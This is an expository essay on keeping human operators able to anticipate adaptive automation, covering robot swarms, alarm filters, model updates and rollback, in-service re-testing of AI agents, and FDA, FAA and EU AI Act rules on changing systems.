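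Operators can lose communication with others when they need it most. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a submarine technician who monitors a network of nearly a thousand devices for cyberattacks. In a crowded passage where the submarine must avoid radio emissions, the technician is especially busy and can't refer a suspicious alert to specialists ashore. Conklin and colleagues propose that the onboard system then handle more of the routine alerts itself, but they have not yet tested this.

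A system that can continue without direction won't necessarily do well. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) reviews earlier experiments in which swarms searching simple environments did best with no operator. Swarms in environments with many obstacles and narrow passages needed an operator, but their performance fell if the operator controlled them so much that the automation never had a chance to work.

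### Neglect benevolence

The timing of commands matters as well as their number. Operators of several independent robots usually try to return to each one before its performance declines. A swarm can do better if the operator leaves it alone for a while after a command so that the robots can settle, which researchers call neglect benevolence.

*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay fairly close together. When the participant chose a direction, each robot misread it by a random amount. The robots then corrected these errors by averaging their direction with their neighbours' every two seconds.

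A small example shows why this takes time. Suppose three robots in a row misread a command to go north and aim 30 degrees to the left, straight ahead and 60 degrees to the right. Each can sense only its immediate neighbors and averages its heading with theirs. After one round, they aim 15 degrees left, 10 degrees right and 30 degrees right. After three rounds, they aim about 3, 9 and 14 degrees right. The widest difference between them halves each round, from 90 degrees to about 11. A new command brings new misreadings, and the averaging has to start again. If the robots drift too far apart before they agree, they can no longer sense one another and the swarm splits.

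Participants worked under three conditions. In one, commands and pictures arrived immediately. In another, each took 10 seconds to arrive, so participants waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. The third had the same delay, but the display predicted where the robots would be.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
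| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The connectivity score is higher when the robots form a more closely linked group. It was significantly higher in both delayed conditions, apparently because participants waited longer between commands and gave the robots more time to settle. Walker and colleagues took this as support for neglect benevolence. However, participants gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. The experiment therefore shows that frequent commands harm a swarm's cohesion, but not that they harm the mission. The results with the predictive display are a better hint that fewer commands can be enough, since participants who had it gave about a third fewer commands than those without a delay and found nearly as many targets.

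With a second kind of command, participants told the robots to keep a suitable distance from their neighbours. Those who used it most had better-connected swarms, but their robots strayed further from the intended direction. Correcting the spacing too soon interfered with the robots' convergence on a common direction.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally and proved that it occurs in a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the distance from the goal or follows a similar rule. A simplified case with one dimension shows how a later command can produce an earlier arrival. Suppose a swarm's position *x* follows

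d*x*/d*t* = 0.1 × (*g* − *x*),

where *g* is the current goal in metres and *t* is in seconds. The swarm starts at 0 and heads for 10, but the operator wants to redirect it to 6. It counts as having arrived when it settles within 0.1 metres of 6.

| Operator changes the goal to 6 after | Swarm settles after |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 41 s |
| 7 s | 30 s |
| 9.2 s | 9.2 s |
| 11 s | 30 s |
| 15 s | 44 s |

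The swarm moves faster towards a distant goal than a near one. If the operator lets it continue towards 10 and changes the goal to 6 just as it passes 6, it is already where it needs to be. An immediate command makes it slow down early and creep towards 6. A real swarm has many robots and dimensions, so the best moment would be harder to calculate, and missing it might matter less.

This conflicts with the usual advice to correct an error as soon as possible. An operator who sees robots heading in different directions may be looking at a fault, a bad command or a healthy swarm that hasn't settled. Waiting would reveal which it is, but human oversight also requires correcting errors in time. If a healthy swarm takes 20 seconds to settle and a faulty one could reach a hazard in 15, the operator has to act before the behaviour is clear. Acting on every doubtful sign would keep a healthy swarm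 from settling, and the resulting disorder could look like further evidence of a fault.

People learned to time their commands approximately right in a shape-changing task described in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015). Displays that clearly showed the robots' progress towards agreement could improve people's performance. A computer could also recommend when to act, but the survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) notes that finding the best moment means calculating how long the swarm would take to settle after a command at each possible time. It suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following their direction and how well they are staying together.

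Another approach gives the operator commands designed for the whole group. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes a study in which people used a helper robot to steer a swarm the way a sheepdog steers sheep. They did better choosing from a set of ready-made moves than driving the helper directly. The moves were defined by the swarm's outline, so they still worked when the swarm changed shape or split. When driving directly, people had to pay constant attention to the route and to how hard the helper was pushing the swarm.

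### Observers and controllers

Organic computing, a branch of computer science that designs systems to organise themselves, offers a more general way to combine local freedom with central limits. *Organic Computing in the Spotlight* (2017) argues that neither full autonomy nor zero autonomy is desirable. Users should keep ultimate control without having to make the detailed decisions. The field's standard design adds an observer and a controller to the self-organising parts. On the oil platform, it could work like this:

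1. *Local adjustment.* Four section filters decide between themselves how to share 40 lines on the main alarm list.
2. *Observation.* The observer measures how many alarms each section shows and hides, and may predict where the next surge will come from. It combines these measurements into a description of the situation.
3. *Comparison.* The controller compares that description with the operator's goals and limits. For example, every section must have at least five lines, and no filter may hide a valve that failed to close.
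4. *Correction.* If the filters are about to break a limit, the controller changes their settings. It doesn't choose each alarm.

The limits let the operator predict that each section will have between five and 25 lines, without knowing how the filters negotiate. The maximum is 25 because the other three sections must keep at least 15 of the 40 lines between them. This is the second kind of prediction that Billings asked for, the range of allowable behaviour. The operator can tell much less from the limits about whether the filters have chosen the right alarms within that range.

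The observer and controller can also become hard to anticipate. According to *Comparison of Self-Aware and Organic Computing Systems* (2018), the controller may learn, within given rules, which strategy works best, and continually adjusts what the observer monitors. *Toward Organic Computing Approach for Cybernetic Responsive Environment* (2016) describes a version where a simulation updates the limits to fit human requirements to the system. If the limits or the measurements can change, the operator has to track them as well as the filters.

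Each section could store the five-line minimum and the rule about valves, and keep applying them if communication failed. It couldn't enforce the total of 40 without knowing how many lines the other sections were showing. A fixed maximum of ten lines per section would keep the total within 40, but a section could no longer use space that another didn't need.

Ashcraft and colleagues tested a related idea with people, although their system was not an observer/controller from organic computing. Thirty-six participants guided 100 simulated robots that searched for the best of several sites in the way honeybees choose a nest. Robots that found a good site returned to a central hub and recruited others, until enough of them agreed. Participants could attract robots to a location by placing a beacon there. One group of 12 could use eight beacons at a time, and another group could use only one.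 The third group also had one beacon, along with a module that monitored robots entering and leaving the hub and let only one to five leave towards a beacon before others had to return from that direction.

The module was meant to protect the swarm from bad commands while letting good ones through. It improved results with two simulated operators, one that kept to its map and one that revised its choices when the robots reported back. With the module, the swarm chose the best site in 52 percent of runs with the first operator and 63 percent with the second. Under the other two arrangements, the figures were no more than 34 percent and 46 percent. The results with human operators were different. Each participant had one trial with an accurate map, one with a map that left out the best site and one with a map that was wrong about the quality of most or all of the sites. The table shows how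 many of the 12 people in each group got the swarm to choose the best site.

| | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon and module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate map | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Best site missing | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong site qualities | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Total, out of 36 trials | 25 | 22 | 18 |

The differences between the totals were not significant, but the effect of more influence depended significantly on the quality of the map. With an accurate map, eight beacons let people interfere too much, and in four of the 12 trials the swarm failed to settle on any site in time. With a wrong map, eight beacons let them explore and check the map. The module sometimes left participants with too little influence to break a tie between two similar sites. It had helped a simulated operator that never questioned its map, but many real participants questioned theirs, and the limit on bad commands also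 restricted their corrections.

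## Limiting, announcing and re-approving change

Limits on a learning system may prevent helpful changes as well as harmful ones, which was also the risk with the module in the swarm experiment. Designers can restrict when a system changes, how far it can change or how long a bad change lasts. Someone then has to explain the remaining changes to the operator and decide whether the system's earlier approval still holds.

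### Freezing a model between scheduled updates

The simplest limit is on timing. Engineers freeze the platform's alarm filter and replace it on a known date, such as the first Monday of each quarter. Until then, the same alarms in the same plant state always produce the same list, and operators can prepare for the change. The drawback is that the filter cannot adapt to anything new before that date, even a problem that every operator has noticed.

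The best interval between updates depends on how quickly the plant changes and how long operators take to relearn the filter. As an invented example, suppose that a filter left unchanged hides one more important alarm each month than it did the month before, and that operators miss six alarms after each update while they relearn the filter. The table shows how many extra alarms they miss in an average month.

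| Time between updates | Missed because of drift | Missed during relearning | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |

Monthly and yearly updates are equally bad here, for opposite reasons. With *n* months between updates, the total is (*n* − 1)/2 + 6/*n*, which is lowest at about three and a half months. In practice, a filter left unchanged for a year would probably need a bigger update, so relearning would take longer than the table assumes.

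A frozen model can also surprise people, because its inputs may change. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital that replaces its patient-records software. The new software may organise the same information differently, and a diagnostic model trained on the old records can misinterpret it. Doctors would then see a sudden change in the model's behaviour.

### Learning out of service

Engineers can let a second copy of the filter learn from the platform's records while operators keep using the frozen one. When the copy seems better, reviewers compare the two and decide whether to install it. Operators can predict the current filter as well as before, and reviewers can give them a list of differences before the switch. But until then, operators get no benefit from what the copy learns, even during an unusual disturbance that lasts for hours.

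The review is the weak point. The specification described earlier contained 45,000 decisions to show or hide an alarm. If retraining reverses only 2 percent of them, reviewers have 900 changes to consider, which is 15 hours of work at a minute each. They may never get through them all, so they should probably start with the alarms that the old filter showed and the new one hides, since operators are least likely to notice when an alarm is wrongly hidden.

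Relying on test scores is quicker, but the more copies engineers test, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. Suppose a copy that is no better than the current filter has a 5 percent chance of passing. If engineers try 20 such copies and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance for makers of AI medical devices, asks manufacturers that reuse test data to explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

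### Limits on what may change

If the filter has to adapt during a shift, designers can set bounds on its learning, like the controller's limits in the organic computing example. The operator can then rely on those bounds even without being able to predict the exact list. But bounds also exclude some good changes. For example, a ban on hiding fire alarms is normally sensible, but it would also prevent the filter from hiding false alarms that a faulty detector sends every few seconds.

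Richard and colleagues describe checkers that compare each action an AI agent proposes with precise rules and block any violation before it takes effect. Some researchers promise only that an agent will obey its rules with a stated probability, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If that probability were 99.9 percent, 10,000 runs could include about ten violations. A checker also needs a rule that a computer can test, and "support the commander's intent" is too vague to test.

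A limit on each change does not limit how much the system changes over time. A filter allowed to reclassify ten alarms a week could reclassify 520 in a year, more than a tenth of the 5,000 on the platform, without exceeding its weekly limit.

Richard and colleagues also discuss freezing the parts of a system that are responsible for its actions while letting other parts, such as its memory, adapt. This does not guarantee that the system will keep responding to the same inputs in the same way. If the alarm filter uses a memory *m* of earlier shifts, the list is *L* = *f*(*a*, *s*, *m*), so it may change whenever *m* does, even if engineers freeze *f* permanently.

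### Rolling back an update

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version when a new one disappoints. Operators get back a system they know but lose all the improvements in the update, including those unrelated to the fault.

Rollback works best when it is quick. In the earlier example, an update lowered the team's score from 95 to 87 out of 100, and the score rose to 97.5 once the operator had relearned. If engineers restored the old model on the first day, the score would return to 95. If they waited until the operator had relearned, the operator would accept the old model's answers on the 90 cases that the new model had got right. The old model is right on only 72 of those, and the operator would add 7.5 by solving the other ten cases alone, for a total of 79.5. A late rollback could therefore do more harm than the update did. Operators who remembered their old habits would recover faster,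 provided someone told them about the rollback.

Rollback is harder when a system has memory. Richard and colleagues note that restoring an earlier state discards whatever the system has built on since then. A mistaken belief may also have spread to other agents, and it can keep causing damage until every copy is corrected.

A rollback also depends on someone recognising that the update was bad. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria or a plan for resetting devices to a previous version. Setting the criteria in advance should help, because after a release people may disagree about whether a few bad results justify a rollback.

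### Notices and demonstrations

The easiest way to announce a change is a notice that the system changed on a certain date. Operators then know that some of their expectations may be wrong, but not which ones. Hatherley recalls that guidance on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which left many doctors confused and distrustful.

A notice can also create too much trust, because it might restore confidence in a system that has not improved. Solomon and colleagues cite research in which merely telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures, and other research in which users often kept their trust when an update had made performance worse.

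Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared a notice with three kinds of demonstration in an experiment with an agent that moved around a grid. Participants corrected the agent over five rounds, and each time the system chose a replacement from a set of agents trained in advance.

Sixty-nine participants received only a notice, and the new agent took over automatically. Of those who compared the old and new agents and chose one, 62 saw both agents on the grid they had just been correcting, 76 on a random grid and 73 on the grid where the agents' scores differed most.

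As the section on updates described, people who saw the largest difference were much better at rejecting harmful updates than those who saw the same grid again. But when an update had improved the agent on the grid that participants had corrected, those who saw that grid again recognised the improvement more often (89.8 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for those who saw the largest difference). Replaying the case that an operator complained about is therefore a good way to show that engineers have dealt with it, but it reveals little about what else they have changed.

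By the end, agents in the largest-difference group scored an average of 9.77 points across 18 test grids, compared with 9.02 in the random-grid group and 8.11 in the notice group. People in the notice group could not reject updates, and about a third of their automatic updates failed to improve the agent's average score, so the ability to reject updates may account for much of the gap between that group and the others.

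Participants' opinions did not reliably show which kind of demonstration worked best. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds, and people who saw the same grid again gave the highest ratings for being able to see how their feedback had changed the agent.

On the oil platform, engineers could replay the recorded shutdown in which the most lines differ between the old and new filters' lists, and let operators judge the changes. The computer in the experiment chose the grid using the agents' true scores, so it could have just displayed which agent was better on that grid. Engineers have no such scores to choose by, because they rarely know which hidden alarms were important. One extreme case can also mislead, since a filter that does badly in a strange shutdown may do better in 50 ordinary ones. The experiment's participants were not experts, and a grid with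 a few coloured balls is much easier to judge than a list of alarms.

### Explaining old and new behaviour

A demonstration shows that two versions behave differently but not why. To explain the difference, Hatherley considers bi-factual explanations, which compare two events that both happened. An operator might ask why the filter showed a pressure alarm in March but hid the same alarm in June. For the simple learning filter described earlier, the complete answer is that operators ignored the alarm three times, so its score fell below the cut-off.

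There is no such short answer for a large model, so software would have to construct an approximate one. Hatherley's warning about rationalisations applies here too, since they can lead people to accept wrong outputs. In one experiment the article cites, explanation software produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. Comparing two versions would also give busy operators more to read.

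Another option builds on the model card, a short document about a model's performance for different groups and conditions. Hatherley suggests that developers could issue an "update card" after each change, covering new performance figures, changes in the training data and any shift in the model's errors or biases. They could also report whether the model has become more liberal or conservative, for example in how readily it diagnoses a disease.

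Hatherley objects that developers often neglect to revise such documents, and that keeping them current may be impossible if the model changes every other day. The information may also be too general for a decision about one patient. Reading that a filter's accuracy has risen from 95 to 96 percent does not help an operator decide whether to worry about a missing pressure alarm. A card listing the situations in which the filter now hides alarms it used to show would be more useful, even if it gave no reasons.

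Hatherley finds weaknesses in the other remedies too. Thorough testing of an updated model does not show how well people will work with it, and compatibility-aware retraining can reduce the gain from an update. The article suggests that, until better methods exist, models simple enough for people to follow may often be the best choice in high-stakes work. Hatherley argues that the joint performance of the person and the model matters more than the model's accuracy alone, and that researchers dispute the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate.

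Most of these objections show only that a remedy is incomplete. They also put a lot of weight on understanding the system's reasoning. Participants in the grid experiment got no explanation of why the new agent behaved differently, but seeing a large difference still helped them reject bad updates. An operator with little time may need to know where a filter has changed more than why it has changed.

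### Test evidence that expires

All these announcements depend on somebody knowing about the change. Testers rely on similar knowledge when they treat their results as valid until engineers declare a change to the system. After reviewing established testing methods, Richard and colleagues concluded that evidence about AI agents can go out of date without a declared update.

They illustrate this with the imagined system that keeps the ships' shared picture of the sea. With a few details added, the problem develops like this:

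1. *Approval.* Testers examine the system in a known state, before it has built up any memory of the mission.
2. *First watch.* The system combines reports from radar, aircraft and underwater sensors. It stores what the sensors detected along with its own inferences, such as that a slow contact is probably harmless.
3. *Handover.* The next officer inherits this memory, and the system uses it in later judgements. The system also decides which sensors to consult, so it may seek less information about a contact that it has already classed as harmless.
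4. *Later watches.* The system's behaviour now depends on a memory that did not exist during the tests. Its software and version number are the same, so normal procedures give nobody a reason to repeat them.

Erasing the memory at each handover would restore the system that the testers approved, but it would also defeat the system's purpose of giving the incoming officer a continuous picture.

The evidence can expire at different rates. A test showing that the system reads radar messages correctly might stay valid for years, while a test of how it classifies doubtful contacts could be out of date within weeks. New instructions, tools or operating policies can also change an agent's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same.

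Richard and colleagues based their analysis on 240 testing practices from public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and on a dozen interviews. Classified programmes may already deal with some of these problems. The scenario's logic is still hard to dispute, because tests of a system without memories are weak evidence about the same system with thousands of them. They also cite an experiment that varied only an agent's memory and traced changes in its behaviour to what it remembered. Nobody has measured how quickly memories would change a system's behaviour on a ship.

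### Re-testing in service

If a system can change without a declared update, testing has to continue while people are using it. Richard and colleagues describe one way to do this, using a frozen twin, a copy with the same model, settings and starting memory as the system that passed the tests. Testers regularly give the twin a sample of the inputs the working system has received and compare the results.

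Even identical copies of an agent can respond differently, so testers need to measure this variation first by repeating the same tasks with everything else held constant. Suppose two identical copies disagree on 6 percent of cases, while the twin and the working system disagree on 9 percent. In a sample of 100 cases, the difference is three cases, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000, it is 30 cases, about four times the standard deviation of 7.5 expected from chance.

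A real difference between the copies may mean that the working system has learned something false, or that it has learned something true about local shipping that the twin lacks. Testers can change parts of the memory and observe the effect, but to trace a change to its source they need a record of where each memory came from. Richard and colleagues say such records are rare in practice.

Monitoring software that updates its baseline for normal behaviour as the system changes can miss a slow decline, just as comparing each model only with last week's version would. Richard and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed reference as well.

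### Approvals with expiry conditions

An approval can also state when it will lapse, most simply by giving a date, such as six months after the tests. A limit on hours of use would probably track the growth of a system's memory more closely. The approval could also be reopened when measured behaviour has changed by more than a set amount, which Richard and colleagues call behaviour-triggered re-accreditation. They also want each remaining uncertainty assigned to someone who is responsible for acting when a condition is met.

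They acknowledge that nobody has settled how much change, or what kind, should lead to new tests, a rollback or withdrawal. If the threshold is too low, staff will face constant re-approvals and may start to treat them as a formality, but if it is too high, a system may stay approved after it has changed too much for the original evidence to apply.

Operators also need to be able to anticipate the expiry of an approval. If approval lapsed during a shutdown on the platform and the filter switched off, the operator would suddenly face 300 more alarms. It would be safer to keep the filter running until the shutdown is over, warn the next shift and give them a fixed filter they had already practised with.

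### Predetermined change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a medical device. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make specified changes later without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and when a change still requires a new application.

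In the 2024 version, the FDA wants a plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer should state how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically. If it will, the manufacturer may need to set boundaries for the updates. The manufacturer should also explain whether every device will change in the same way or devices will adapt to individual hospitals or patients, and why.

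The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the previous version to guard against a slow decline in overall performance. If a version fails the agreed tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should not release it. In one hypothetical example, a manufacturer makes a planned improvement to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different standard of correctness from the one in the plan. It would need to apply for approval again because its method differs from the planned one.

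Another of the FDA's hypothetical examples resembles the platform's alarm filter. Software in an intensive care unit monitors signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. If retraining enabled the software to predict instability in advance, the manufacturer would need new authorisation to advertise and use that ability.

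The sensitivity test protects performance better than it protects nurses' expectations. Suppose, with invented figures, that the original software detects 900 of 1,000 unstable episodes and the test allows sensitivity to fall by up to two percentage points. Retrained software that detects 890, with far fewer false alarms, would pass. Its 110 misses might include all 100 episodes that the original missed, in which case nurses could keep making nearly all the same extra checks. But if the original had detected all 110, the nurses would be checking the wrong patients. The test result would be the same in both cases, while the compatibility score would be 0.99 in the first and 0.88 in the second.

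The guidance does give users some help in anticipating the device's behaviour. The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan, describe the changes made so far and explain how users will hear about new ones, for instance through a version history. It also asks manufacturers to consider whether users will see the version number when they review results, whether they can read the new label before installing an update, and whether they can decline the update. Manufacturers are also asked to consider whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and report any clinically meaningful differences. Such a report would come close to the comparison of old and new behaviour that a nurse needs, but the guidance does not require it.

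### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, distinguishes learned AI from learning AI in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Engineers train learned AI in advance and keep it fixed in operation, while learning AI continues to change during use. The roadmap is a plan for developing safety methods and is not binding.

The distinction between learned and learning systems is useful because inspectors can test a learned system as a fixed version and examine its replacement separately. For a learning system, they would also have to judge how it might change. Pilots also benefit from a learned system because they would not have to deal with rules that changed between flights.

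But even a fixed system can be hard to anticipate. The crew whose aircraft struck the runway with its tail in 1976 misread an autopilot that did not learn. Memory also blurs the boundary between fixed and adaptive systems. An AI agent whose model never changes but whose notes accumulate looks like learned AI to someone who inspects the model, even though it behaves like learning AI. Unless regulators count memory as part of the system, an agent like the one in the watch-handover scenario could pass as fixed.

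### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems as systems that may adapt after deployment. Its rules for high-risk systems are similar to the FDA's plans. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe these planned changes, so the organisation using the system should know about them. Article 15 addresses the filter feedback loop by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

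Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to protecting the operator's ability to anticipate the system. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. People can recognise unexpected performance only if they know what to expect, as Billings argued about pilots. The provider's documents must also explain how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements, including Article 14, through any planned changes. On paper, the Act therefore protects operators' expectations as well as measured performance, but it does not say how to test whether those expectations are still accurate after a change.

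These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the warship's filters.

### Testing anticipation directly

None of the three approaches sets a minimum standard for how well operators can predict a system after it changes. Richard and colleagues do not set one for military systems either. They leave the operator's ability to supervise largely outside their assessment, and they regard the lack of criteria for adequate awareness, workload and time to intervene as the largest unsolved problem.

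A basic test would be fairly easy to design. Before an update to the intensive-care software, nurses could review 40 recorded episodes and predict whether the current version would sound an alarm in each. After reading the new label or watching a demonstration, they would do the same for the new version. If their correct predictions fell from 34 to 26, the manufacturer could improve the announcement or delay the release, even if the software had passed its own tests.

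The recordings would have to include many software errors. If the software is right 95 percent of the time, a nurse who knew nothing about it but always judged the patient correctly would predict its output in 38 of 40 typical episodes. That score would reflect the nurse's knowledge of patients, but the test is meant to show whether the nurse knows where the software goes wrong.
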